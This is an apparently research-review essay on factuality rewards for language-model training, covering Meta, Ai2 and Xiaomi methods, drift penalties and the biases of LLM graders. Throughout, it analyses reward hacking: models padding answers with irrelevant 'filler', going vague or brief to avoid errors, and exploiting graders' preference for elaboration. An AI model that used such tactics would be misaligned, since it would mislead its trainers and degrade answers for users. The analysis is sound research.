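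They also argue that models can hack the Meta reward with supported but irrelevant claims, which they call "filler". About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler, and the reward rose with the amount. But the other methods that produce long answers produced filler at least as often. Filtering removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from the trained model's biographies and 1.4 from the base model's. On AlpacaFact, it removed 4.4 from the trained model's answers and 4.0 from the base model's. This short run therefore did not clearly teach the model to write more filler, even though the reward favors it.

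Some answers from the first run closely resemble the reply about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do, which earned a smoothed precision of 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. The first run had no relevance score, and losing the comparison would have lowered the reward for these answers by only 0.1.

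The filter also marks some relevant claims as irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. The true fall in precision after filtering is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

### Fragile gain or unfair trial?

The main reason to discount the result is that the model's reward barely changed in 400 steps, so the run can't show how the model would behave once it had learned to raise the reward. The learning rate may also have slowed training. Meta used the same rate to update all the weights, while KnowRL, another of the five methods, trains an adapter at ten times that rate. Amatya and colleagues predicted before the evaluation that the gain would fall far below Meta's. They write that the first run shows the limits of a tenth of the budget rather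 than those of the method.

The short GRPO run cannot fully explain the shortfall, though, because the reproduction was already behind after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before it. In the Meta study, supervised fine-tuning alone produced 10.9 of the 23.1 points of improvement in average precision, or nearly half. It added 10.6 points on biographies and 9.9 on AlpacaFact. When Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the examples that Meta released, precision rose by 0.2 points on biographies and fell by 0.2 on AlpacaFact.

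Differences in testing may explain some of this. The trained model used the required format, with a separate chain of thought, in only 83% of biographies and 60% of AlpacaFact answers, although it never broke the format during GRPO. The test also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which had to hold both the chain of thought and the answer, so some answers could have been cut short.

Even the untrained Llama scored differently in the two studies. In the reproduction, its precision on biographies was 35.8%, compared with 25.9% at Meta, and it gave 20.0 supported claims per AlpacaFact answer, compared with 30.7. The results also depended on the evidence used. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web results, the trained model was significantly more precise than the base model.

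The GRPO result is therefore weak evidence against Meta's reward. The missing gain from fine-tuning is more worrying, because it suggests that the published improvement depends on details of training or testing that other researchers can't easily copy. Amatya and colleagues asked all five research teams about discrepancies between their papers and the released materials. Only the team behind FAITH, one of the other methods, had replied by the time of writing.

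The reproduction's abstract states more broadly that no method significantly outperforms the base model on the common tests, and that the rewards favor format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. For the Meta method, the evidence better supports the narrower statement about a tenth of the budget. Scoring Meta's own trained model with the reproduction's tests would help settle this, because if the gain disappeared there too, the short training run could not be the reason for the reproduction's result.

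### A single mark for the whole answer

Meta kept a precision reward and added other scores to limit the damage. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) changed the accuracy reward itself in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (hereafter the Ai2 study), which first appeared in October 2025. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Training also includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, but no score for detail or relevance.

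The researchers used GPT-4.1 to find suitable questions in WildChat. They searched Google for each question in advance and saved up to ten pages. During training, a retrieval program picks eight passages and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them, which avoids extracting and checking each claim separately.

The checker looks for contradictions, whereas VeriScore looks for support. In the earlier answer about Marie Curie, the grey cat would pass because no document denies it, but the wrong date of death would reduce the whole reward to 0. A true but obscure detail costs nothing under this rule. An invented detail that is too obscure to refute costs nothing either, so it matters that the researchers evaluated long answers by the share of claims with support. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

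| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a grader to compare a model's answers to general requests with another model's. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length. Even without it, the binary model's shorter answers had a win rate of 59.3%, about the same as the base model's 59.4%.

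On long answers, the binary reward was only 3.1 points better than VeriScore at reducing unsupported claims. It had a larger advantage in answer quality, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and the binary model lost 0.8. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Answers therefore had about 16 fewer incorrect claims on average, which most readers would welcome. But biographies are a favorable test because more than two-thirds of the base model's claims were wrong. The Xiaomi study's all-or-nothing reward also did much better on biographies than on LongFact. The Ai2 researchers don't report these counts for questions that the base model already answers well.

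The reward also encourages the model to answer "I don't know", because on a short question that response earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

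The Meta recipe had the opposite effect in the reproduction. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, the base model declined to answer 81% of questions and the trained model 41%. Per 1,000 questions, correct answers rose from 34 to 52, while wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. Nearly all of this change came from fine-tuning on Meta's examples, before GRPO began. GRPO was unlikely to reverse it, since a response that admits ignorance and makes no claims scores 0 for precision.

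### What the VeriScore comparison leaves out

The Ai2 results do not show that a binary reward beats the full Meta reward, because Ai2's VeriScore run, as the researchers describe it, had no relevance score. It was therefore closer to Meta's precision-only run. The relevance score restored the win rate at Meta, so it might also have recovered much of Ai2's loss on AlpacaEval.

The researchers also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps instead of their usual 2,000, to prevent further damage to general performance. Stopping early probably helped its AlpacaEval score and may have limited its gain in precision. A fair comparison would train the same model once with the binary reward and once with Meta's precision and relevance scores together.

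### Why the binary reward needs a drift penalty

On its own, an all-or-nothing reward gives a model even more reason to say little than a precision reward does. An extra claim can turn a 1 into a 0 but can never improve an answer that already scores 1, and an answer with no claims has no risk of scoring 0. In the Ai2 study, only the drift penalty, whose strength depends on β, counters this incentive.

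The mathematics shows how the penalty can protect detail. If training could reach the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the trained model would give each answer y to a question x the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_ref is the base model's probability and r is the reward. With a binary reward, training multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the base model was twice as likely to give one error-free answer as another, the trained model still is. This is the sense in which the binary reward, as the abstract of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* puts it, preserves the distribution of error-free responses.

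With a binary reward, two versions of an answer that both contain an error, or both contain none, keep their original relative odds. VeriScore's continuous score can change those odds. Suppose one answer has a precision of 0.80, and a blander version reaches 0.82 by replacing a few details with generalities. With β = 0.003, the formula implies that training multiplies the bland version's odds relative to the original by about 800.

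Keeping only the error-free answers can reduce average length if brief answers are more often error-free. Suppose that 80 of every 100 answers from the base model are detailed and 20 are brief, and that 8 of the detailed answers and 18 of the brief ones contain no errors. Keeping only those 26 answers raises the share of brief answers from 20% to 69%. The fall from 30.0 to 13.6 claims on biographies could therefore happen without any reward hacking.

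The size of β mattered a great deal. At β = 0.001, the Ai2 model produced short, uninformative answers, which raised its reward but lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval. At β = 0.003, it stayed informative and still made fewer errors. The experiment shows that a model can cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers when the penalty is too weak, although the researchers write in a plain-language summary that it can't.

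The formula alone does not predict this failure. At both values of β, the factor e^(1/β) is so large that almost all the probability should go to error-free answers, in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers an explanation. Without a penalty, many models earn the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same correct answer. A small penalty singles out the base model restricted to correct answers, but a real network can usually only approximate that model. A weak penalty favors whichever approximation makes the fewest errors, even if its answers have little variety.

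Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, of which A, B and C are correct:

| Model | A | B | C | D (wrong) | E (wrong) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ideal result | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Close to the ideal | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 93% |
| Collapsed onto one answer | 5% | 5% | 88% | 1% | 1% | 98% |

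If a network can't reach the ideal and has to choose between the last two models, the choice depends on β. The collapsed model is correct five percentage points more often but has moved much further from the base model. With these probabilities, the objective favors the collapsed model once β falls below about 0.064. (That threshold belongs to the toy example and can't be compared with the values in the Ai2 study.)

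Dymetman does not discuss long answers, but the argument also applies to them. A network can't easily learn to remove every error from a detailed biography while leaving the rest unchanged. Staying brief is much easier to learn and avoids most errors. When the penalty for departing from the base model is weak, the extra reward for avoiding those errors outweighs the penalty for giving less detail than the base model usually does.

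The Xiaomi study fits this explanation, since it had no drift penalty and its models made fewer claims after training despite the richness rating. Its reward was also stricter, requiring support for every claim, so the missing penalty may only partly explain the drop.

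## How much depends on the grader and its prompt

All the rewards compared so far take their inputs from language models that follow written instructions. The Meta reward adds 0.1 for a win however the relevance prompt is worded, but the wording helps determine which answers win. A different grader or a reworded prompt could therefore change what training encourages, even if the formula stays the same.

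Researchers make four separate choices here. They choose the model that grades answers during training, the wording of its prompt, the form of its verdict (a choice between two answers, a rating, or a yes or no) and the grader that evaluates the finished model. These were the choices in the three main studies, leaving wording aside:

| | Meta study | Ai2 study, binary reward | Xiaomi study |
|---|---|---|---|
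| Training grader | Llama-3.1-8B for relevance, Llama-3.3-70B for claims | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Form of verdict | Win or loss against the base model; each claim supported or not | Whole answer contradicted or not | All claims supported or not; richness in three steps |
| Evaluation grader | GPT-4o for win rate, original VeriScore models for claims | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, or GPT-OSS-120B for questions with a source document |

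The Xiaomi study reused its training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, for part of the evaluation. With this grader, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B on questions with a source document rose from 47.1% to 79.4%. Some of that gain could reflect the grader's biases. But LongFact results graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, showed a similar rise, from 38.0% to 73.0%.

### What the Meta study tested

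Every Meta run with a relevance score used the same small grader and the same prompt. Chen and colleagues varied the weight μ given to the grader's verdict, but they report no run with a different relevance prompt or a stronger training grader.

The researchers have some indirect evidence about how much the gains depend on the grader. For the win rate, they replaced the Llama grader with GPT-4o and used a prompt from AlpacaEval. To count claims, they replaced Llama-3.3-70B with the original VeriScore models, an extractor built on Mistral and a verifier built on Llama 3. The gains remained after both changes, so they can't come entirely from quirks of the training graders. The claim check is less independent than the win-rate check, because both verifiers belong to the Llama 3 family and both use Google results.

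Success with a second grader does not show that the first grader's prompt was unimportant. Write W(w) for the win rate that GPT-4o gives a model trained with wording w. Chen and colleagues measured W for a single wording and got 54.4%. Sensitivity to the wording is the difference

$$W(w_2) - W(w_1),$$

which requires a second model, trained with a second wording. That model might have scored 48% or 60%, and the published result is compatible with either. Testing one trained model with two graders answers a different question, namely whether its improvement is visible to more than one grader.

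Even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because two graders can share a weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model can learn to get high scores from graders, including some not used in its training, without giving better answers.

### Changing the question at Ai2

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* comes closest to testing the effect of the grader's instructions. Besides their binary reward and VeriScore, the Ai2 researchers tried using a grader's 0 to 10 rating of an answer's overall quality as the whole reward. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 68.1% for Qwen3-4B.

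The rating also did little to improve quality. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score went from 54.7 to 55.0 and its Arena-Hard score from 18.7 to 18.0. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 87.2 to 82.2. The researchers give an example in which correcting a factual error raised an answer's score by only 0.1. They conclude that the grader gave more weight to thorough coverage than to accuracy.

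Meta's relevance grader also ignores factual errors, as instructed, but its score adds at most 0.1 to a reward that otherwise depends on precision. The Ai2 run shows what can happen when nothing counterbalances a quality grader, but it is poor evidence about the effect of one with as little weight as Meta's.

The Ai2 researchers also tested three other factual rewards. One gave an answer 1 or 0 depending on whether its VeriScore precision reached 0.5. Another used the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. In the last, the same verifier that produced the binary reward rated factuality from 0 to 10. The short answer about Marie Curie, with its unconfirmed grey cat and wrong date of death, shows how differently these rules treat the same text:

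| Scoring rule | Full answer | Without the date | Without the date and the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, whole answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| VeriScore precision | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| VeriScore with a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of claims not contradicted | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Factuality rating, 0–10 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more | 8 or more |

(The ratings are what the prompt's scoring guide implies, not output from the verifier.)

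All three variants lowered the trained model's answer quality somewhat. The thresholded score remained sensitive to style. Judging by the table, one reason may be that an answer above the threshold gains nothing from removing its remaining errors, while one just below it can pass by adding a few safe generalities. With the contradictions-only score, the model wrote correct statements that were less relevant to the question. With the factuality rating, it learned to write in styles that the verifier happened to favor.

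The rating is the most informative case because so little else changed. The printed prompts for the binary verdict and the rating have the same opening, four steps and lists of what counts as an error, but their scoring rules at the end differ. Under the binary rules, the verifier does not penalize a statement that the documents neither support nor contradict. Under the rating rules, it scores how confident it is that the answer contains an error, and gives a 5 when the evidence is unclear. A true but obscure detail could therefore lower the rating, although both prompts list harmless background information as correct. A general statement is safe under both sets of rules. This may be why the rating favored some styles, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

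A few lines at the end of a prompt can therefore change how a grader treats detail. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the form of the verdict changed along with the instructions.

The researchers credit their reward's success to judging the answer as a whole and giving a binary score. The factuality rating supports the use of a binary score. The evidence for judging the answer as a whole is weaker, because the two VeriScore variants split answers into claims but also differ from the binary reward in other ways. A cleaner comparison would extract the claims and give a score of 1 only if the evidence contradicted none of them.

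### Two descriptions of richness at Xiaomi

In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried Gemini-Flash as the training grader. It gave worse results than GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as stricter and more effective on questions with a source document, despite its own tendency to hallucinate. They give no figures and list the lack of a systematic test as a limitation.

The grader's strictness matters a great deal when the reward is all-or-nothing. In the earlier example, adding ten claims to earn the top richness rating was worthwhile only if each had about a 98% chance of passing. If a stricter grader lowers each chance to 95%, the chance that all ten pass falls from 82% to 60%, and the model does better by leaving the claims out, even though the reward formula is the same.

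The printed prompt is very strict. It instructs the grader to label a sentence unsupported unless a clear excerpt from the source backs it, and not to use its own knowledge. A correct detail that the source omits therefore fails. This suits questions about a given document, but it discourages a model from adding information from outside the source.

The prompt also raises a doubt about what the richness rating measured. According to the paper's text, an answer with "no extra details" gets the full density penalty, while a rich and comprehensive one escapes it. The printed prompt has no density scale. Instead it has a completeness score from 0 to 2:

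| Step | Density penalty in the text | Completeness score in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 if the answer gives only what the question needs | 0 if it offers no explanation |
| Middle | 0.5 if it adds some relevant information | 1 if the explanation is incoherent, too thin or too wordy |
| Highest | 0 if it is rich and comprehensive | 2 for a "complete, clear, and concise explanation" |

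The two scales can rank answers in opposite orders. If someone asks why Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize, a clear three-sentence reply could get the top completeness score and still get the full density penalty. A page that also covered her childhood and later career would avoid the penalty, but a grader might mark it down as too wordy.

Wang and colleagues don't explain whether or how the completeness score became the density penalty. If they reversed it, so that 2 meant no penalty and 0 a full one, the part of the reward meant to prevent short answers may have encouraged them. They may instead have used a separate prompt for density. The answers would probably have shrunk in either case, since the all-or-nothing score encourages a model to say less. But if the grader was rewarding concision, the experiment didn't fairly test whether rating richness works.

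### Measured effects of wording, length and order

The effect of wording alone is easier to measure outside training. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders 880 items, each with two instructions that had the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each prompt unchanged to measure how often a grader disagreed with itself, and subtracted that from the result.

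Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when graders rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the loss on the next most affected task. In the other three tasks, graders answered yes or no about a fact or chose between two texts. Coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers collapsed its scale to two values, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the gap. The tasks also used different texts, so the form of the verdict may not be the cause. Still, the result gives some support to Meta's choice of a forced comparison over a rating.

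Smaller experiments have had similar results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials of each, and the majority verdict on several questions changed with the prompt.

The effect of flipped verdicts on training depends on which answers they favor as well as how often they occur. If a new wording flips 5% of verdicts at random, it adds noise that largely averages out over thousands of questions, but flips that consistently favor one kind of answer will push the model towards that kind. Even a small bias would be enough to do this, since at λ = 0.01, Meta's detail score added only about 0.0024 to the reward for some eight extra supported claims. With relevance weighted at 0.1, a wording that raised the longer answer's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points would add the same amount.

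The prompt's wording can also make the score less useful for training, even if the grader still prefers the same answers. At the reproduction's win rate of one-third, most groups contain both winners and losers. If a stricter prompt cut the win rate to 10%, only about one group in three would contain both, and the model could learn nothing from the score in the others.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen graders on answers built from true and false statements. They padded some of the answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's own training grader, strongly favored the padded answers. The estimated effect was 1.78 on a log-odds scale, which means a padded answer beats an equally accurate unpadded one about 86% of the time. The strongest of the fifteen graders showed no such preference.

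Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 86% adds 0.036 to the Meta reward, as much as raising precision by 3.6 percentage points. This is a rough guide at best, because Xu and colleagues used a different prompt and Meta's includes an instruction to disregard length. Xu and colleagues also warn that comparisons alone can't separate a preference for elaboration from real differences in quality, but their estimate is credible here because they added the clauses independently of accuracy.

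The same grader slightly favored whichever answer came first, with an effect of 0.35, meaning it would pick the first of two equal answers about 59% of the time. This should matter less in training, because the trained model's answer always comes before the grader's own answer. All four answers in a group therefore get the same advantage, and most of it cancels out. Elaboration, however, varies from answer to answer, so training can reinforce it.

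The effect of order also depends on what the grader has to judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, found that graders gave consistent verdicts in both orders for 70.3% of comparisons of overall quality but only 61.9% of comparisons of relevance. Asking Meta's grader only about relevance would target the intended property more directly but might make its verdicts less stable.

GPT-4o, which produced Meta's published win rates, seems to favor length less. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured its preference for expanded answers at −0.04, close to neutral, while Llama was among the graders that favored them, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44. On long answers to questions, however, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found 248 cases in which GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one, and 171 cases of the reverse. At Meta, GPT-4o's preference for the trained model fell when a larger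 detail weight added many more claims, so any preference for length was not decisive there.

Not every test finds a length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports length-bias values below 0.011 for all 21 graders it covers, with GPT-4o-mini's the highest. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content. The 2026 result comes from one pairwise prompt and one way of measuring length, and the researchers caution against generalizing from it. These findings differ so much that only a test of Meta's grader with Meta's prompt can show how that combination behaves.

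### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would be to train several models that differ only in the relevance prompt and the grader used in training. All would start from the same fine-tuned Llama model, use the same questions and receive the same precision reward, F/(T+1), with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. The test would use four prompts (the original and three paraphrases that human readers accept as equivalent) and two graders (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a much stronger model).

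Swapping only the grader would not isolate its effect, because under Meta's prompt the grader also writes the answer that the trained model has to beat. A stronger grader would therefore set a higher standard. The test should give both graders the same stored answers from the base model and present each pair of answers in both orders.

Results vary between training runs even with identical settings, so each combination should be run with several random seeds. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations make 24 runs, and three more without a relevance score would provide a baseline. If win rates from runs with the same settings typically differed from their average by about 2 points, the difference between two prompts with the same grader would have a margin of error of about 3 points. That would be enough to show whether the relevance score's 10.9-point gain depends heavily on the prompt's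 wording, but not to detect a difference of one point.

People should then judge informativeness, meaning how much true and relevant content an answer gives. They would compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and unsupported claims would be marked so that invented details earned no credit. With 100 answers from each of the eight combinations and the baseline, they would have 900 to judge. The 27 training runs would be expensive too, given the hardware that each of Meta's runs needed.

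If results varied no more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt, the 54.4% win rate could fairly be credited to the method. If instead GPT-4o's win rates changed with the prompt while the human ratings stayed level, the models would have learned different ways to score well with GPT-4o, and the published win rate would be little evidence of informativeness.

Researchers could first try an experiment that needs only one training run. They could save that run's groups of four answers, have every combination of prompt and grader judge them, and check whether the verdicts that changed tended to favor longer, vaguer or more confident answers. A consistent preference would justify the full set of runs. If they found none, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model trained with another prompt might develop a style that none of the saved answers has.
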